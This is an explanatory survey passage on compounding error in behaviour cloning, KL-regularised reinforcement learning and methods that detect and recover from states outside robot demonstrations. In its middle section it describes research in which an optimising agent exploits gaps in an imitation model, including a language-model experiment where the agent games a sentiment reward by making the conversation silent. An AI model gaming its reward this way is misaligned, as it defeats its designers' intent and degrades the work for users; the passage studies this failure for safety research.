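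$$\text{lost reward}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\,T\;=\;T^2p,$$

where $p$ is now the average of the $p_t$.

For some tasks this pessimism is realistic. Suppose a robot walks along a narrow beam, earns a point for each correct step, and falls off at the first wrong one. With $p=0.01$, it loses about half a point on average over 10 steps and 37 points over 100, so making the task ten times as long makes the loss about seventy times as large.

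*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems in which the loss actually grows with $T^2$, so no one can prove a better rate for cloning in general. In one of them, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it, and errs 1 percent of the time when that earlier item is correct. When the program must use its own previous output instead, the paper's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

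The loss grows more slowly if mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose one wrong action loses at most $u$ points when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the total loss is then at most $uTp$, which grows only linearly with $T$ if $u$ stays constant. But $p$ must now be the error rate in the states that the learned policy reaches. Behaviour cloning does not measure or reduce that rate, but DAgger does, because the demonstrator labels those states.

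Task length may matter less when the policy can represent what the demonstrator does. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studies policies that see only part of the state and learn from experts that see all of it. The cloned policies' losses depended strongly on task length, whereas an earlier study found little dependence when policies could match their expert. The paper suggests that errors may compound more because of this kind of mismatch than because of a shortage of recordings.

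### Why counting mistakes fails for continuous actions

In these bounds, any difference from the demonstrated action counts as a mistake. A cloned steering angle of 1.31 degrees is wrong if the driver chose 1.30, and a continuous prediction almost never matches exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this for a simple class of curves. From $n$ exact samples, a learner can reduce its error to about $1/n$, but it still misses the exact value at a new input with probability 1. With a mistake probability of $p=1$, the bound becomes $T^2$, which is no help because a task of $T$ steps can lose at most $T$ points.

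One way around this is to divide the range of actions into intervals and let the policy choose an interval. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, show that the resulting rounding error grows only polynomially with the length of the task if the system is stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that in general such rounding errors can grow exponentially. For continuous actions, the outcome therefore depends on both the size of each error and how it evolves in the system afterwards.

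### The lane example

A one-line model of a car in its lane shows how much this depends on the system:

$$x_{t+1}=\rho\,x_t+d_t,\qquad |d_t|\le\varepsilon,\qquad x_0=0.$$

Here $x_t$ is the car's offset from the lane centre in metres. The number $\rho$, which depends on both the car and the cloned policy, is the fraction of that offset left after one step if the agent takes exactly the cloned action. $d_t$ is the sideways shift caused by departing from that action. The band width $\varepsilon$ limits this shift, so in this example $\varepsilon$ is in metres per step instead of degrees.

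Each departure carries over into later steps, multiplied by $\rho$ each time. The offset is largest if the agent departs by the full $\varepsilon$ to the same side at every step, which gives

$$|x_T|\;\le\;\varepsilon\,(1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{T-1})\;=\;\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\rho^T}{1-\rho}.$$

For $\rho=1$ the sum is simply $\varepsilon T$. With a band width of 5 centimetres per step, the largest possible offsets are:

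| $\rho$ | Effect of the cloned action | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | removes a tenth of the offset | 0.33 m | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| 1 | leaves the offset unchanged | 0.50 m | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 1.1 | adds a tenth to the offset | 0.80 m | 58 m | 6,890 m |

With $\rho=0.9$ the offset approaches half a metre but never reaches it. With $\rho=1$ it grows steadily, and with $\rho=1.1$ it grows exponentially, even though the agent stays inside the same band in all three cases. The largest offsets show only that the car left the road much earlier.

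These are worst cases, and random departures partly cancel out. If the car shifts 5 centimetres left or right at random, its typical offset after 100 steps with $\rho=1$ is half a metre instead of 5 metres. With $\rho=1.1$, however, the typical offset is almost 13 metres after only 50 steps. And if an agent earns reward by steering to one side, its departures will not be random, so they will not cancel out.

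The value of $\rho$ can also vary between states. The driver in the earlier example never strayed more than 20 centimetres from the centre, so the recordings can support $\rho=0.9$ only within that distance. If the car departs by another 5 centimetres to the same side at every step, it can pass 20 centimetres after five steps. If the cloned policy then steers slightly the wrong way, with $\rho=1.1$, the offset can exceed 4 metres after another 20 steps. The half-metre limit assumed that the policy would still steer back towards the centre beyond 20 centimetres, where it had no demonstrations.

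### Why a stable system is not enough

In control theory, a system is *exponentially stable* if the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially over time, as it does in the lane example when $\rho$ is below 1. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning can be unsafe even if the system is stable both when left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. They construct problems of this kind in which the learned policy's error in use is larger than its error on the demonstrations by a factor proportional to at least $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling. The value of $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200 steps.

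The result covers every method that learns only from recordings, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as the policy it produces depends only on the current state and varies smoothly with it. If the policy adds noise, the noise must follow the same distribution in every state.

A pair of systems with two variables, $x$ and $y$, and two controls, $u$ and $v$, shows where the error comes from. With one choice of the constants in the construction, the first system is

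$$x'=1.4x+0.6y+u,\qquad y'=-0.6x+0.2y+v,$$

and the second is

$$x'=-0.9x+0.6y+u,\qquad y'=0.2y+v.$$

Both systems are stable without any control. In every demonstration $x$ starts at zero, and the demonstrator sets $u=-0.6y$ and $v=0$, which keeps $x$ at zero while $y$ decays. The recordings from the two systems are identical. They show how to respond to $y$ but not to $x$.

Near the origin, a smooth policy that copies the demonstrator must be approximately $u=ax-0.6y$, where the data do not determine $a$. Each step then multiplies $x$ by $1.4+a$ in the first system and by $-0.9+a$ in the second. A small error in $x$ shrinks only if $a$ is below $-0.4$ in the first system and above $-0.1$ in the second, so no value of $a$ works for both. Even with the best compromise, $a=-0.25$, the error grows by 15 percent per step in either system, or roughly a thousandfold in 50 steps.

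In the first system, doing nothing would have been safer than copying the action $-0.6y$, because $y$ pulls $x$ back towards zero and the copied action removes that pull. The demonstrator could safely remove the pull because it could also correct $x$ directly.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a problem built on this idea. As they trained an ordinary cloned policy, its error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error when deployed rose. Eventually, random actions did better than any of the learned policies. So a cloned policy can match the demonstrator very closely in every demonstrated state and still amplify its own mistakes, and keeping actions within a narrow band around that policy will not prevent this.

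The outcome is worse if the system is unstable without control, because the error can then double at every step. For systems with enough variables, no kind of policy avoids this if it learns only from the recordings. These theorems show that such problems exist, but not that a typical robot task is one of them.

Better data can remove the difficulty. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the demonstrations spread out sufficiently around the usual path, and the demonstrator stabilises the system, the error of ordinary cloning grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. More complicated policies can also avoid the worst case in some stable systems. Suppose that an offset changes by a factor of either $1.1$ or $-1.1$ per step and the agent doesn't know which. If it applies the correction for each case in turn, one of the two will bring the offset to zero.

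### What action chunks and added noise change

Many robot policies carry out several planned actions, called a *chunk*, before observing the state again. This *open-loop* execution can help if the policy's corrections amplify errors. Control engineers usually distrust it, though, because the robot cannot correct itself between observations.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time, limits how much errors compound in systems that are stable without feedback. If the chunks are long enough, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task lasts. During each chunk, the system's own stability shrinks past errors before the policy can react to them. The chunks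 need not be very long, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system. Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that the learned policy would stabilise some model of the system, though the model need not be accurate.

Robot arms often meet the stability condition because the policy only specifies where the hand should go, and a fast low-level controller moves it there. In a simulated tool-hanging task, success rates rose sharply when the arm executed slightly longer chunks of actions. Planning a long chunk but executing only its first action did not bring the same gain. On a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback, chunking severely hurt performance. Keeping a car in its lane is more like the running robot case, because the car's offset does not shrink without steering corrections.

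For such systems, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead. They add small random disturbances to the expert's actions as the robot executes them, but record the actions the expert intended, so the recordings show the expert correcting small errors. When the training data mix disturbed and undisturbed demonstrations, the bound on the error grows only in proportion to the length of the task. In their tests this worked about as well as DAgger, without running the learned policy to collect data. Policies trained on the disturbed actions rather than the intended ones failed badly.

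In simulation, policies that make a new decision at every step have performed as well as chunked ones, which casts doubt on the usual explanation that chunking helps because it leaves fewer decisions to get wrong. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested *delayed* policies, which base each step's decision on an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, delayed policies did as well as chunked ones or better.

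Their explanation is that an older observation predates the latest errors and so tends to be closer to the demonstrations. For a class of smooth, deterministic systems, they show that the error of an ordinary policy can grow like $2^T$. For chunked or delayed policies, the growth is at most $(k+1)^{T/k}$, where $k$ is the length of the chunk or delay. With $T=100$ and $k=50$, this limit is 2,601, compared with about $10^{30}$ for an ordinary policy.

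Compounding error is not the only cause of failure. Lazzati and colleagues note that people often pause during demonstrations, for example when the robot's gripper reaches a drawer handle. A policy that takes only the current state as input has no information about how long the pause has lasted. On four harder tasks, delayed policies performed worse than chunked ones, and the researchers attribute the remaining gap to how chunked policies combine predictions made from observations of different ages.

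*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* reaches a similar view in a different way. With only 100 demonstrations, a policy worked best when it executed four actions at a time, even though its expert reacted only to the current state. This suggests that compounding error matters most when data are scarce. In general, though, measures against compounding error only modestly changed the best number of actions to execute at a time. Whether the expert's behaviour depended on the past had a larger effect.

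### When the cloned policy is wrong and the penalty is strong

So far the band's centre has been a single cloned action. Methods that use the KL divergence need a probability distribution, and for continuous actions this is usually a bell curve. A neural network computes its mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ from the state. If the agent's own actions follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is

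$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12.$$

Suppose a car is well to the right of the lane centre and should steer 2 degrees left, but the cloned policy's mean action is to steer straight ahead. The agent has learned to steer 2 degrees left on average, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. If the cloned policy's standard deviation is also 1 degree, the agent's KL divergence from it is 2. If the cloned policy's standard deviation is 0.1 degrees, the divergence is about 247. The second cloned policy is no more accurate than the first, but the penalty for departing from it is more than a hundred times as large.

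Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that cloned policies often have very low variance away from the demonstrations. In a network trained on demonstrations of a simulated hand opening a door, the predicted variance was small along the demonstrated paths and almost zero elsewhere. It fell further in those other places as training continued. Training rewards a good fit to the demonstrated actions, and no term in the loss makes the variance large where there are no demonstrations.

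The penalty is therefore strongest in the states where the cloned mean is least reliable. Rudner and colleagues show that the penalty's training signal grows with $1/\sigma_0^2$, without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero. In the car example, the same 2-degree disagreement produces a signal a hundred times as strong when the standard deviation is 0.1 degrees as when it is 1 degree. In their experiments, this growth made learning slow and unstable and the final policies worse, even though the agents could practise in the environment and discover better actions for themselves.

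Setting a minimum for the standard deviation prevents the penalty from exploding, but the penalty still pulls the agent towards a poor action. A fixed-width band has the same fault, because it is just as narrow around a guess as it is around a well-supported action. Rudner and colleagues also tried a distribution that gives more probability to extreme actions, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

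They replace the network with a *Gaussian process*, which predicts an action by comparing the current state with the recorded ones. Its variance is small near the recorded states and rises to a high default value far from them, so the penalty weakens there and the agent is freer to act on what it has learned. With this change, KL-regularised learning clearly outperformed the leading methods of the time on a range of walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

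Whether to weaken the constraint depends on its purpose. An agent practising in a simulator benefits from freedom in unfamiliar states, because its mistakes there do little harm and it learns from them. For an agent that must not fail, weakening the constraint removes the limit where the agent knows least. Both agents need an accurate measure of their uncertainty, but the second should use it to decide when to stop, turn back or ask for help.

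### When an optimiser looks for what the limit allows

An imitation model's uncertainty, even when justified, can cause trouble if an agent searches for ways to exploit it. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyses agents that maximise an imperfect reward while a KL limit keeps them close to an imitation of a trusted demonstrator. Developers often train language models in roughly this way, first to predict human text and then by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The danger comes from differences between the imitation and the person it imitates.

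A small divergence from the cloned policy does not guarantee a small divergence from the person it imitates. Suppose a driver never uses the hard shoulder, but in some state the cloned policy uses it with probability 0.001. The cloned policy is a good imitation by the usual measure, since the driver's divergence from it is only 0.001. An agent that copies the cloned policy exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the driver, because the agent sometimes does what the driver never does. Even an agent that always takes the hard shoulder in that state has a divergence of only $\log 1000\approx6.9$ from the cloned policy.

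Better imitation may not close this gap. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal *Bayesian* imitator, which averages the predictions of every hypothesis about the demonstrator that the data have not ruled out. The hypotheses are computer programs, and each additional bit in a program's length halves its initial weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator well, and choose an event that has never happened, such as the first sight of orange lane markings.
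2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until that event and afterwards predicts whatever earns nearly the most reward.
3. Both programs have made identical predictions so far, so no recording can favour the first. The second has a lower weight only because it is longer. If it needs $\Delta$ more bits, its weight is smaller by a factor of $2^{\Delta}$.
4. When the event happens, the imitator must give at least this small share of its probability to reward-seeking behaviour. An agent that switches to that behaviour adds about $\Delta$ bits to its divergence, and it does so only once.

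The number of additional bits is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe. With $\Delta=100$, the whole switch adds about 69 *nats* of divergence (nats are the unit when the logarithms are natural). Averaged over a million later actions, this is less than 0.0001 nats per action, so it would hardly count toward a limit on the average divergence per action.

More demonstrations help little, because the bound does not depend on their number. The simplest event an agent has not yet seen becomes more complex as its history grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

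Cohen and colleagues show that limiting *total variation distance* instead of KL divergence is worse. Total variation distance measures how much probability two policies assign differently. Under a limit on it, the actions that become more likely are exactly those that maximise the imperfect reward, even if the imitation is perfect. A finite KL divergence at least excludes any action to which the imitation gives zero probability.

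### The language-model experiment

To test parts of the argument, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. They had an agent write a teacher's lines in a conversation while the original Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned between 0 and 1 points for each student reply, depending on how positive a separate program judged it to be. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The agent's total divergence from Mixtral was capped at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

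The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, and a silent teacher could collect many of these in one conversation. With 20 nats of permitted divergence, the agent also removed blank lines between turns to fit in more empty replies. It used much of the permitted divergence on the first few turns. Once the conversation consisted of silence, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence.

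An agent kept within 10 nats of the original model can still always do something that the model would do in only one of about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats away from the people whose text the model had learned to predict.

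The conversations also became worse. GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts and judged the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7 percent of cases and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7 percent. It judged the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent in 82.3 percent of cases. Lengthening the conversations under the same total limit did not make silence rarer, and with 20 nats silence became more common. The average divergence per token fell, but more of each conversation came after the switch.

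Cohen and colleagues ran the experiment only three times at 20 nats and four times at 10, and they discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had not learned to earn much reward. The experiment shows that an optimiser can push a good predictive model into simple behaviour that the demonstrators would rarely or never show. They acknowledge that it does not test their claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general. Silence was simple and earned a high reward, but the reward was not the reason it was simple.

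### An imitator that asks for help

The alternative that Cohen and colleagues propose is an imitator that gives no probability to an action unless all its plausible hypotheses do. It keeps the hypotheses with enough weight after seeing the data and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three hypotheses about a driver remain:

| Action | First | Second | Third | Lowest |
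|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Use the hard shoulder | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 |

The lowest values add up to 0.70. With the remaining probability of 0.30, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do. The more the hypotheses disagree, the more often it asks.

If one of the remaining hypotheses describes the real driver correctly, the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an action can never exceed the driver's own. An agent that stays within 10 nats of this cautious imitator therefore also stays within 10 nats of the driver, and it can never take an action that the driver would never take. A low enough threshold for keeping hypotheses retains the correct one with high probability, but it also retains more of the others, which tends to mean more requests for help. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier result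 showing that these requests become rare over time, since the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum.

Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. A group of separately trained models might stand in for the hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the important possibilities. The agent also needs someone to ask for help, and staying close to human behaviour could limit how far it can surpass people. The negative result is also limited because no real system performs the ideal Bayesian reasoning that the proof assumes.

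Keeping every action near the cloned one rules out the sudden switch in this argument. An optimiser can still add up small departures in the same direction, which makes the worst case in the lane example likely. It can also move towards states where the cloned action happens to serve the reward. A narrower band slows this down but does not correct a cloned action that is already wrong. Because the band depends on the cloned policy being right in the current state, the agent also needs a way to tell whether the demonstrations cover that state.

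## How can a robot recognise the edge of the demonstrated states and move back?

A robot can check whether the demonstrations cover its current state by fitting a boundary around the recorded states and testing which side of it the current state is on. Statisticians call this *support estimation*. The boundary has to be tight, because a region that covers the entire state space also contains every recording. The usual aim is to find the smallest region that holds a chosen share of the demonstrated states. If $P(B)$ is the probability that a demonstrated state lies in region $B$, and $\mu(B)$ is the region's volume, this means solving

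$$\min_B\;\mu(B)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(B)\ge\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the region is the whole demonstrated state set. Engineers often choose a slightly lower value, such as 0.95, so that a few odd recordings do not enlarge the region. Because $P$ is not known exactly, every practical method approximates the region from a finite set of recordings.

### Drawing the boundary

Scholkopf, Williamson and colleagues, in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, describe a widely used approximation, the *one-class support vector machine*. In its most common form it gives a state $x$ the score

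$$g(x)=\sum_i c_i\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}-\rho.$$

Each recorded state $x_i$ adds a bump to the score $g(x)$ that is highest at $x_i$ and fades with distance. The weights $c_i$ add up to 1, and $\rho$ is a threshold. Training chooses the weights and threshold by solving an optimisation problem that standard software handles reliably. A state counts as demonstrated if $g(x)\ge0$, and a higher score generally means that the state lies further inside the demonstrated region.

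The designer sets a number $\nu$ between 0 and 1, which plays the role of $1-\alpha$. At most a fraction $\nu$ of the recorded states lie outside the boundary, and at least a fraction $\nu$ have a weight above zero and so help shape it. With 1,000 recorded states and $\nu=0.05$, at most 50 lie outside the boundary and at least 50 help shape it. Under mild conditions, both fractions approach $\nu$ as the number of recorded states grows.

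The designer also chooses $\gamma$, which sets the width of the bumps and therefore how the region fills the gaps between recordings. Suppose drivers pass an obstacle either 1 metre to its left or 1 metre to its right, and each side has half the weight. With $\gamma=5$, the bumps add up to 0.5 on either path and to less than 0.01 at the obstacle, so the boundary excludes the obstacle. With $\gamma=0.3$, they add up to 0.65 on the paths and 0.74 at the obstacle. The estimator would then give a collision a higher familiarity score than either path the drivers took.

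Scholkopf and colleagues bound the probability that a new state from the same source falls outside a slightly enlarged version of the region. This limits false alarms but not the number of undemonstrated or dangerous states inside, which matters more for safety.

One-class support vector machines also struggle with inputs that have very many dimensions, such as images. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, use two neural networks instead. One network, $f$, has random parameters and never changes. The other, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce the first one's outputs, but only on the expert's recorded pairs of state and action. It tends to succeed near those pairs and fail elsewhere, so the size of its error measures how unfamiliar a pair is:

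$$\text{score}(s,a)=\exp\!\big(-\sigma\,\lVert\hat f(s,a)-f(s,a)\rVert^2\big).$$

A transition, meaning a pair of consecutive states, can be given a score that is near 1 when the pair is familiar. In *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity*, Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2022) fitted this kind of score to 50 expert transitions for each of two simulated robots. The score was close to 1 for those transitions and fell gradually as they added more noise to them. A gradual fall helps with recovery because the robot can use it to tell which direction leads back to the demonstrated states.

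The method has weaker theoretical guarantees than older kernel-based estimators. The two networks may produce similar outputs for an unfamiliar pair by chance, though comparing many outputs at once makes this less likely. In principle, training could make the second network match the first everywhere, which would make every pair look familiar. Wang and colleagues did not see this with ordinary training.

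Wang and colleagues use the score as a reward during practice, not as an alarm. In a simulated driving task with one human demonstration, a cloned policy covered an average of 14 percent of the track before a collision. After practice with this reward and a penalty for ending far from the demonstrations, the policy averaged 64 percent, and the best of five runs finished the track. The reward was near zero in collisions and near-collisions, even though the human driver had never hit anything.

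### Why one boundary for the whole task can exclude the start

*Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) points out that a single region fitted to all the recorded states can exclude states that every demonstration visits only briefly. Suppose each demonstration has 100 steps, and a robot arm starts somewhere in a loading area, leaves at once and never returns. The starting states make up 1 percent of the recorded states. If they are spread out, the smallest region that holds 95 percent of the recorded states can exclude the whole loading area, so the robot would start outside the boundary.

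Collecting more demonstrations doesn't help, because starting states still make up only 1 percent of the demonstrated states. Longer demonstrations make the problem worse, because that share approaches zero as the task gets longer. Any stage that takes up little of the task's time can have the same problem, though less severely.

Lee and colleagues address this problem by fitting a separate function $g_t$ to the states recorded at each time step $t$. The data for the first step then come entirely from the loading area. This leaves less data for each boundary. With 120 demonstrations of 100 steps, each function is fitted to 120 states instead of 12,000. The robot also has to keep pace with the demonstrator, because a robot that is ten steps late is compared with the wrong states. If the demonstrations do not line up in time, the method may need more data, by a factor of up to the number of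 steps.

### Derivative-Free Recovery

Lee and colleagues combine these boundaries with a recovery policy that needs no model of how actions change the state. They designed it for tasks in which everything comes to rest after each action, as when an arm moves to a commanded position and waits. The robot works as follows:

1. It computes the cloned action $u$ for the current state $x$ and executes it if $g_t(x)>\lambda\lVert u\rVert$. Time then advances to the next step.
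2. Otherwise, it takes a very small test action in a random direction and measures $g_t$ again.
3. If $g_t$ has risen, it takes a further, still cautious action in the same direction. If not, it takes that action in the opposite direction.
4. It computes the cloned action for the new state and returns to the first step.

$\lambda$ is the most that $g_t$ might fall for each unit of action. Suppose $\lambda=0.1$ per centimetre and the cloned policy proposes a 4-centimetre move, which could lower $g_t$ by as much as 0.4. If $g_t$ is 0.6, the robot makes the move. If $g_t$ is 0.3, it starts to recover, and its test and recovery actions are limited to 3 centimetres in total. The rule depends on the size of the cloned action but not its direction, so near the edge it also blocks large moves that would have led back inside.

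The method is "derivative-free" because the robot cannot calculate which action raises $g_t$ and has to try one. This works best when actions are reversible. For example, if a test action pushes a cup the wrong way, the opposite action moves the arm back but not the cup.

No step in the procedure checks whether recovery is possible. The permitted size of the recovery actions is proportional to $g_t$, so they shrink to nothing as the robot approaches the edge, and it halts. The robot can also get stuck further inside, where every small move lowers $g_t$ but $g_t$ is still too low for the robot to take the cloned action. In simulation, Lee and colleagues stopped each recovery after 500 iterations. In most of the 50 recoveries they plotted, $g_t$ reached the level at which the cloned policy could resume.

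### What the safety proposition assumes

Lee and colleagues state that the robot never enters a forbidden state if these conditions hold:

- An action of size $\lVert u\rVert$ changes the state by at most $K\lVert u\rVert$.
- $g_t$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states.
- The designer sets $\lambda=LK$.
- The robot starts inside the estimated region.
- The estimated region contains no forbidden state at any time step.

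The main step of the argument is short. An action can lower $g_t$ by at most $LK\lVert u\rVert$, and the robot executes a cloned action only if $g_t(x_t)$ is larger than that. Therefore

$$g_t(x_{t+1})\;\ge\;g_t(x_t)-LK\lVert u_t\rVert\;>\;0.$$

The recovery actions stay inside the region for the same reason.

The published proof, however, has $g_{t+1}(x_{t+1})$ on the left, which does not follow. The constant $L$ limits how much one function changes between two states, but not how much the functions for two time steps differ in the same state. If the arm barely moves from its starting position, it is still inside the region for the first step, which is the loading area. The region for the second step lies elsewhere, so the arm is outside it and the argument cannot continue.

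The safety claim still holds if the algorithm is changed slightly so that the robot halts whenever the next step's function is negative. After each cloned action, the robot is still in the region for the step it has just completed, which contains no forbidden state, and the first condition keeps it in that safe position when it halts. The published algorithm does not specify this halt, and it permits no recovery action of any size when $g_t$ is negative. Using one function for the whole task would also repair the proof, but it would bring back the problem with the starting states. Alternatively, if the functions for consecutive steps never differ by more than $d$ in any state, the stricter rule $g_t(x)>\lambda\lVert u\rVert+d$ keeps the robot inside each new region.

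The safety rule can also stop the robot from making any progress. With $\lambda=LK$, every cloned action the robot executes must end inside the region for the current step. In the example, the first region is the loading area and the second does not overlap with it, so the rule would block even the demonstrator's first move. A designer can choose a smaller $\lambda$ to get the arm moving, but the proof no longer applies.

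Many machines do not meet these conditions. A car travelling at 30 metres per second keeps moving when the steering command is zero, so it violates the first condition. The last condition is hard to verify from safe demonstrations alone, and a poor choice of $\gamma$ can violate it.

### Results in simulation and on a surgical robot

In Lee and colleagues' simulated task, an arm pushed a cylinder to a goal while avoiding two forbidden zones. A program trained on the task by reinforcement learning supplied up to 120 demonstrations. The researchers set $\nu=0.05$ and left the joint angles out of the support estimate, because irrelevant variables greatly increased the amount of data the estimator needed.

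Averaged over different numbers of demonstrations, recovery led to 83 percent fewer collisions than the cloned policy alone, but the robot completed the task only 65 percent as often. The gap in completions narrowed with more demonstrations. Attempts also took longer, averaging 1.5 seconds instead of 0.13.

A third version stopped near the edge instead of moving back, and it also had few collisions at every amount of data. Most of the safety gain therefore seems to come from recognising the edge. Moving back mainly let the robot finish attempts it would otherwise have abandoned.

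The other experiment used a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to follow a red line on gauze while a moving platform disturbed the gauze. The more than 50 demonstrations contained no disturbances and never left the line, so they did not show how to correct a deviation. An attempt counted as a collision if the tool strayed more than 4 millimetres from the line, and as a success if it followed the line for at least 40 millimetres without a collision. With recovery, the success rate rose from 24 to 52 percent and the collision rate fell from 76 to 12 percent. The robot halted in the remaining 36 percent of attempts.

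Recovery probably raised the success rate in the surgical task because it added a skill the cloned policy lacked. In the pushing task, it more often interrupted a policy that would have succeeded anyway. The safety proposition does not apply to the surgical result, since the moving platform changes the state even when the robot stands still.

### Recovering from camera images

For the surgical robot, software first reduced each camera image to a few numbers, such as the distance to the line. Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, instead train a network to find a useful description of the image. The network $E$ turns an image $s$ into a point in three-dimensional space, and training pushes it to satisfy

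$$E(s')\approx E(s)+a,$$

where $a$ is the commanded movement of the gripper and $s'$ is the next image. If the gripper moves 2 centimetres to the right, so does the point. The point therefore tracks the gripper's position, and any direction in this space is also a direction in which the gripper can move. Six recordings of the arm moving around the workspace, 1,741 steps in all, were enough to train $E$.

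A second network estimates the density $\rho$ of the demonstrations, meaning how often the demonstrator's gripper visited each position. The density depends on where the object is, so the network takes the first image of the attempt as input, along with whether the gripper is open or closed. If it used the current image instead, it could infer the gripper's position and assign a high density there, wherever the gripper was.

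The recovery action, $\eta\,\nabla\rho(E(s))$, is a step in the direction that increases the density fastest, so the robot needs no test action. The robot executes a weighted average of the cloned action and the recovery action, with more weight on the cloned action where the density is high. This makes the transition smoother than an abrupt switch between policies, although two opposite actions can cancel out.

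Reichlin and colleagues tested the method on a physical robot that had to pick up a small cylinder and drop it into a larger one. A person had demonstrated the task 120 times with virtual-reality controllers.

| Test | Cloned policy: grasped | Cloned policy: dropped in target | With recovery: grasped | With recovery: dropped in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal start | 25% | 25% | 70% | 55% |
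| Gripper displaced at the start | 30% | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Training actions shifted by one step | 0% | 0% | 70% | 50% |

The displacement test used only object positions where the cloned policy could normally complete the task, which may explain why recovery did better there than from a normal start. The last row is the most surprising, because the cloned policy never succeeded on its own. The density depends on where the object is, so moving towards higher density must have guided the gripper towards the object and done part of the task.

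The density measures how often the demonstrator was in a place, not what to do next, so this guidance can pull the gripper towards a spot where the demonstrator lingered. On a second task, pushing the object to the target, recovery raised the success rate only from 20 to 25 percent. That would be one more success if the robot made 20 attempts, as in the first test.

### Returning the object instead of the arm

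Reichlin and colleagues trained $E$ to ignore objects, so their method can return the gripper to a familiar position but cannot do the same for an object such as a bottle. In *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning*, Gao, Li and Figueroa (2024) instead estimate the density of the object's positions in the demonstrations. When the object is somewhere unfamiliar, the robot moves it back to a demonstrated position, and then the cloned policy takes over.

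Gao and colleagues also correct a weakness in following the density's slope. For a bell-shaped density, the slope is more than 30,000 times smaller at five standard deviations from the centre than at one, so the recovery action almost vanishes where the robot needs it most. They keep the direction of the slope but set the speed separately, so that the object moves faster when it is far from the demonstrated states.

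The robot needs a policy that can move the object where it has no demonstrations. Gao and colleagues train one on the original recordings to turn a desired object motion into robot actions. Like Doshi and colleagues, they use relative positions, here measured from the object, so a push learned on the left half of a table also works on the right.

Each task was demonstrated in one area and tested with the object in another. In simulation, success rose from 10 to 93 percent for pushing a T-shaped block and from 0 to 80 percent for fitting a square nut onto a peg. With a real arm, success at moving a bottle rose from 0 to 70 percent. In the demonstrated area, the cloned policy moved the bottle successfully in only 60 percent of attempts.

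Gao and colleagues then added recordings from 100 unfamiliar starting positions to the training data for each simulated task. Without a separate recovery policy, the retrained policies succeeded in 80 percent of attempts with the block and 76 percent with the nut, and they did no worse in the demonstrated area. The approach requires rigid objects with known shapes and positions. It also checks only the object's position, which is an imperfect measure of how much an image-based policy's input differs from its training images.

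### Recovery methods of 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods return the robot to an earlier point in the task instead of moving it toward states where the demonstrations are denser. In *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model chooses checkpoints from the demonstration videos, such as the moment just after a grasp. During execution, the robot keeps track of the checkpoint it passed most recently. When a detector raises an alarm, the arm returns to the recorded position, discards its old plan and tries again.

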